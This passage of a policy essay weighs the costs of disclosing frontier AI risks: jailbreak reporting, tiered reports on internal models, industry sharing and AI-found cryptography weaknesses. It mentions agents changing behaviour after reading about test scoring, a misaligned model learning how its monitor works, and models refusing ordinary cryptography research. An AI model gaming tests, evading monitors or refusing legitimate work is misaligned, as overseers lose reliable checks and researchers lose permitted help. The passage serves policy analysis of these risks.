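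The critics have the better case on prevention. SB 53 did not require a report on the year's most prominent AI attack even after it happened, so the law could hardly have stopped the attack. Supporters can fairly reply that SB 53 was meant to produce evidence for stronger laws. By that measure the past year has gone better for them, although much of the evidence came from voluntary reports, outside researchers and a lawsuit under other statutes. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that lawmakers questioned AI executives at a hearing in October and called for a comprehensive set of safeguards. *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (KTVU, 2026) reports that on 7 December they introduced bills for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. If the bills pass,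 California will for the first time require frontier developers to stop some work, as well as report on it.

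## The harms of disclosure and ways to limit them

If California's new bills pass, officials and the public will probably see more evidence about frontier models. Some of it could do harm by helping someone misuse a model or attack the company that built it, pushing rivals to move faster, or ending up in the training data of later models. Companies also have commercial reasons to stay silent, so it matters how good the evidence is for each of these dangers.

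### Help for attackers

Disclosure is most clearly dangerous when nobody has fixed the flaw. An attacker who reads a working method can use it the same day, which is why Anthropic withheld nearly all the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found. Publishing a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards, carries the same risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attack plans. Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks.

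These reports show that people misuse models, but not that they learned how from a developer's research. Many jailbreakers post their methods on social media. In research by one of the two authors, combinations of simple, publicly available techniques produced tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. Universal jailbreaks work on a wide variety of harmful requests. Published techniques therefore help attackers, but so many are already public that one more paper on a familiar technique would probably help them much less than a paper on a new and powerful one could.

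Disclosure can also expose a developer's own defences. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that details of a company's monitoring or safeguard testing could point attackers to weaknesses. The attacker might be a misaligned model that has read how its monitor works. They do not measure this risk, but one of their examples offers some support for it. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A knowledgeable person with access can therefore find such weaknesses, though in this case the access helped Anthropic because a friendly tester found them and told the company.

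Some safety information is much less sensitive. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the practices that shape a model's behaviour from the safeguards that catch violations. An attacker would gain little from reading the principles a company used in training, but a great deal from knowing the exact score at which a monitor raises an alarm.

### Pressure on rivals

Charnock and colleagues worry that if a company announced that the share of its internal computing used by models doing AI research had risen from 20% to 50%, competitors would speed up their own automated research. This is plausible, but again they offer no measurement. Companies also advertise each new model heavily, which presumably hurries competitors more than a figure in a safety report would.

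Disclosure could also lower standards. A company that learns of a rival's weak internal rules can argue that its own are good enough by comparison. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies both allow for weaker safeguards when competitors have weaker ones, so a company could use a rival's disclosure to justify relaxing its own safeguards. But hiding the weakness would not make the first company safer, and regulators can't correct a weakness they don't know about.

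### Safety research as training data

Developers train models on text from the internet, including papers and news stories about misbehaving AI. A later model may learn from these what a typical safety test looks like, which tricks monitors miss, or that people expect an AI to scheme.

Published risk research has already influenced a model trained on it. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4, early versions of the model repeated fictional details from an Anthropic experiment on deception because their training data included transcripts that the company had released with the study. This doesn't show that the model became better at passing tests, which would be much more worrying.

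The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence on that point, although the agents learned about the test by searching the web, not through training. They changed their behavior because of what they read about the scoring, even though it did not apply to OpenAI's version of the test.

Researchers can put a distinctive marker in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. This works only if developers look for the marker, and it misses news stories that describe the same experiment but don't include the marker. Developers could remove every discussion of AI safety, which would be more thorough but would make the model less useful for safety research.

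### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What it protects against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay until a repair is ready | Misuse of a specific flaw | Users stay exposed without knowing it, and the company can keep extending the delay |
| Redaction | Attacks on the company's safeguards | Readers can't check the argument or tell a dangerous detail from an embarrassing one |
| Summary figures | Pressure on rivals, loss of trade secrets | A vague figure can hide how close a company is to a threshold |
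| Tiered disclosure | All of these, to some extent | The public has to trust whoever saw the full version |
| Private sharing among companies | Flaws that affect several companies' models | The public learns nothing, and companies outside the group stay exposed |
| Markers and private test items | Models learning the tests | Markers are easy to miss, and outsiders can't repeat a private test |

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 illustrates the problem with vague figures, since its public wording concealed an estimate just below the threshold.

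### Tiered disclosure for internal models

Tiered disclosure requires someone to decide which details go to whom. Charnock and colleagues address this for models that companies use internally for sensitive work, such as doing AI research, producing training data or maintaining the systems that run other models. They list useful disclosures in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They generally recommend summaries for the public and fuller detail for assessors and regulators, but leave the exact split to the companies. Their advice implies roughly the following split for one item from each category.

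| Item | Public | Outside assessors | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: share of internal computing that goes to these models | A general trend, or nothing if that would hurry rivals | The monthly share, under a confidentiality agreement | The share and the underlying computing hours, in a confidential report |
| Usage: share of changes to the training process that human experts review | A general account of the work and the human review | The exact share, the review methods and the systems concerned | The exact share and the review methods |
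| Safety mitigations: how the company tried to defeat its own safeguards | A redacted account of the tests | Full methods and failures, through secure file transfer | The weaknesses that the tests revealed |
| Governance: who can use the models | Approximate number and seniority of staff | Detailed access rules and audit records | The same detail, on a confidential basis |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the safeguard tests, because attackers could follow a list of successful attacks. Companies have the least reason to withhold the share of AI-made changes to their training process that people review. If a company's experts check only 5% of these changes, publishing that number would mostly embarrass the company and hardly help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues include this share among four items that offer significant benefits at little risk, so companies should probably publish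 the exact figure.

They recommend a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its models changes significantly. A company that reported on 1 May 2026 would have owed its next routine report on 30 July, more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. An earlier report would have required staff to recognise that agents with a message board were a significant change, and OpenAI's leaders failed to recognise this in July.

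The scheme may also have excluded the most dangerous model. It covers models that do sensitive work for a company, including running evaluations, but OpenAI's research model was itself being evaluated. A broader definition would cover any model that can reach the company's internal systems, whatever its task.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders will struggle to verify such reports, but they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. That deterrent works only if someone finds out what happened, and with an internal model there may be no victim to prompt an inquiry.

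### Reporting a weakness in a model

Software companies have a well-tested way to handle dangerous findings, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and agrees to keep quiet for a limited time, typically a few months. The maker releases a patch, and the finder then publishes. The silence keeps the flaw from attackers, and the deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry. If the flaw affects several products, a coordinator can tell all their makers. The American centre CERT/CC has done this since 1988, and no single company can make it suppress a finding indefinitely.

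This works badly for weaknesses in AI models, partly because they often can't be patched cleanly. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but a jailbreak exploits something the model learned from an enormous amount of text. The developer can train a filter on known examples, but the filter may miss slightly different versions or block legitimate questions. Google has argued that such repairs need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even so, it is hard to tell when a filter is good enough for the finder to publish safely, and the same jailbreak may still work on another company's model.

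People who find flaws may also have nobody to report them to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that only OpenAI and Anthropic have a specific channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

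Where a reporting channel exists, its confidentiality terms can be permanent. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and similar weapons bars participants from revealing a jailbreak without its consent, even after it has been resolved. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all findings. It is unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. The developers also grade the severity of each report themselves, often by unpublished criteria, even though a serious grade makes their product look bad.

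Anthropic has already adopted better terms for jailbreaks that help with hacking. After the American government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak, the company opened a programme that anyone can use without a confidentiality agreement. Participants may tell other affected developers, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay, which may discourage some skilled people from taking part. A biological jailbreak could do more damage than most hacking ones, which is a reason to keep its details secret for longer, but not to stop the finder from warning another developer.

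Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports by a common standard, notify every affected company and the relevant authorities at once, and set a limited period of silence. It would also publish how long each company took to repair its models. Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers and might benefit from such a system, but the confidentiality terms they quote were written by the companies. FLARE-AI, an early version of part of this system, sends reports about AI models to CERT/CC. Researchers from several American universities released the tool in July 2026, and its success depends on whether developers respond.

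### Sharing among companies

Developers already share some risk information privately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes a voluntary agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025. Under the agreement, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about weaknesses in models, threats to the models' security, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or evaluations. These limits should make companies more willing to reveal flaws to their competitors.

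The Frontier Model Forum reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but gives no examples or numbers. Outsiders cannot tell whether members share their most worrying findings or only the convenient ones. To strengthen such schemes, Kolt and colleagues suggest that each developer pay a deposit before joining and gradually get it back for taking part in good faith, though someone would still have to judge what counts as good faith.

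The forum also warns against rules that would require companies to tell the authorities about any finding they share, because companies would then share less. That is probably true, and near misses in particular may spread faster through an informal channel. But without such a duty, six large companies could know about a hazard while no regulator does. Companies could send regulators the same warnings if regulators agreed not to use them to punish the company that shared them.

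### The cryptography findings of late 2026

Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are too hard for existing computers. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind RSA and elliptic curves, two of the most widely used methods. Governments have therefore adopted new standards for post-quantum cryptography, several of which rely on mathematical structures called lattices. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattices that its unreleased models had found.

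The company had shared the results two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published on the same day as the research, explains that the main result is a quantum attack whose required computation grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than experts had expected. As a simplified illustration, when n doubles from 256 to 512, an attack that needs 2ⁿ steps grows from 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2⁵¹², while one that needs n to the power of log₂ n steps grows only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

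The real attack needs far more computation than this illustration. Even against the weakest versions of the two main standards, it would take many more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which makes it much worse than older attacks that are already hopelessly impractical. The standards also keep n fixed at 256 and gain strength by other means, so they don't grow in the direction that most favors the new attack. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised everyone to continue moving to the new standards. Three days later, NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said it remained confident in them.

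This part of the disclosure went fairly well. Experts had time to assess the results before the headlines appeared, and anyone could then examine the mathematics. The panel also asked AI companies to publish their failed attempts, including which systems had resisted and how much effort each attempt took. Such results are of little use to an attacker, and everyone else can use them to judge which systems deserve more trust.

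Two days after Anthropic's publication, American agencies announced that AI companies had made other discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Nobody said which systems were affected, and it was unclear at first whether the warning referred to the lattice results. On 3 December a British official confirmed that it did not. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the official as saying that the discovery was new and valid, and that questions about why it was secret were "for NSA".

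Some companies knew more than the public. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said it had received a briefing but couldn't give all the details (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Online speculation soon went much further, with fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable (CyberScoop, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). But experts said they had no evidence of AI having cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

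In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) finally explained that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind current encryption and had promptly told the government. They did not disclose which methods were affected, or how or exactly when they had found the weaknesses, but they said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new standards. The agencies could have prevented much of the confusion, without giving attackers anything useful, if they had included those points in plain language on 2 December and said that the discoveries were separate from the lattice papers.

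Withholding the methods is easier to defend, because nobody can patch a weakness in the mathematics behind encryption. The owners of affected systems have to replace their encryption, which takes years. American agencies have until 2030 or 2031 to do this for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest. Withholding the methods for the usual few months would not give most people enough time to be protected.

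Secrecy may not last that long either, since two companies found such weaknesses independently within months. If the chance of someone hostile finding the same weakness were 5% a month, it would have about a 74% chance (0.95⁶) of staying secret for six months and a 29% chance of staying secret for two years. Delay also doesn't protect messages that spies have already intercepted and stored in the hope of reading them later. The delay helps mainly if people use it to replace their encryption, and they need a clear public warning to do that.

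### Who decides what stays secret

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is withholding a finding to protect the public or itself. The companies wrote that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, but did not say who made the final decision. They have a conflict of interest, because a discovery like this advertises their models' abilities and also makes regulation more likely.

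The NSA is also an awkward judge because it both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, so a weakness that stays secret could be useful to it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that private talks with the companies had been going on since the summer, and that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this line of work, partly for fear that China might steal it. He compares the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" but approves of the cooperation. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, writes that the agency disputes the reports of a request to pause.

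Restrictions could also spread from the findings to the research itself. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026) accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears that limits on AI models will cripple academic cryptography and give the NSA a degree of control it has sought for decades. Colleagues have told Grubbs, a cryptographer, that the models now refuse ordinary research requests they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. If that is widespread, the people best able to find replacements for weak encryption are losing a tool that a hostile government can build for itself. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) likewise argues that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger.

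A company can sometimes prove that it holds a result without revealing it. Google tried this in March 2026, when it announced a way for a quantum computer to break a form of elliptic curve encryption with fewer resources. It published a "zero-knowledge proof", which is meant to show that a claim is true without revealing anything about the method. Bischoff recounts in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that outside researchers found a flaw that let them prove false claims in the same way, including that the attack needed no logical operations. Google corrected the proof in April, but the method itself had stayed secret for only a few days. Even a sound proof that the method existed would not have shown whether it was wise to hide it.

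That judgement has to come from someone who can read the full finding and gains nothing from secrecy or publicity. The cryptography panel comes closest, but it saw the lattice results because Anthropic chose to share them, and it can't demand anything else. A stronger panel could require a company or agency to state in writing what harm publication would do, who has received a warning, and what would have to change before it could release the details. The company could also publish a digital fingerprint of the withheld document, as Anthropic did for some of Mythos Preview's findings.

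More readers mean more chances of a leak, so the group would have to be small. The government would probably insist on security clearances. The group would also need to review each secret regularly, because no single end date suits everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their encryption in the first half of 2027, but many hospitals and small businesses will probably still be using the old methods then. They also have no say in when the details come out.
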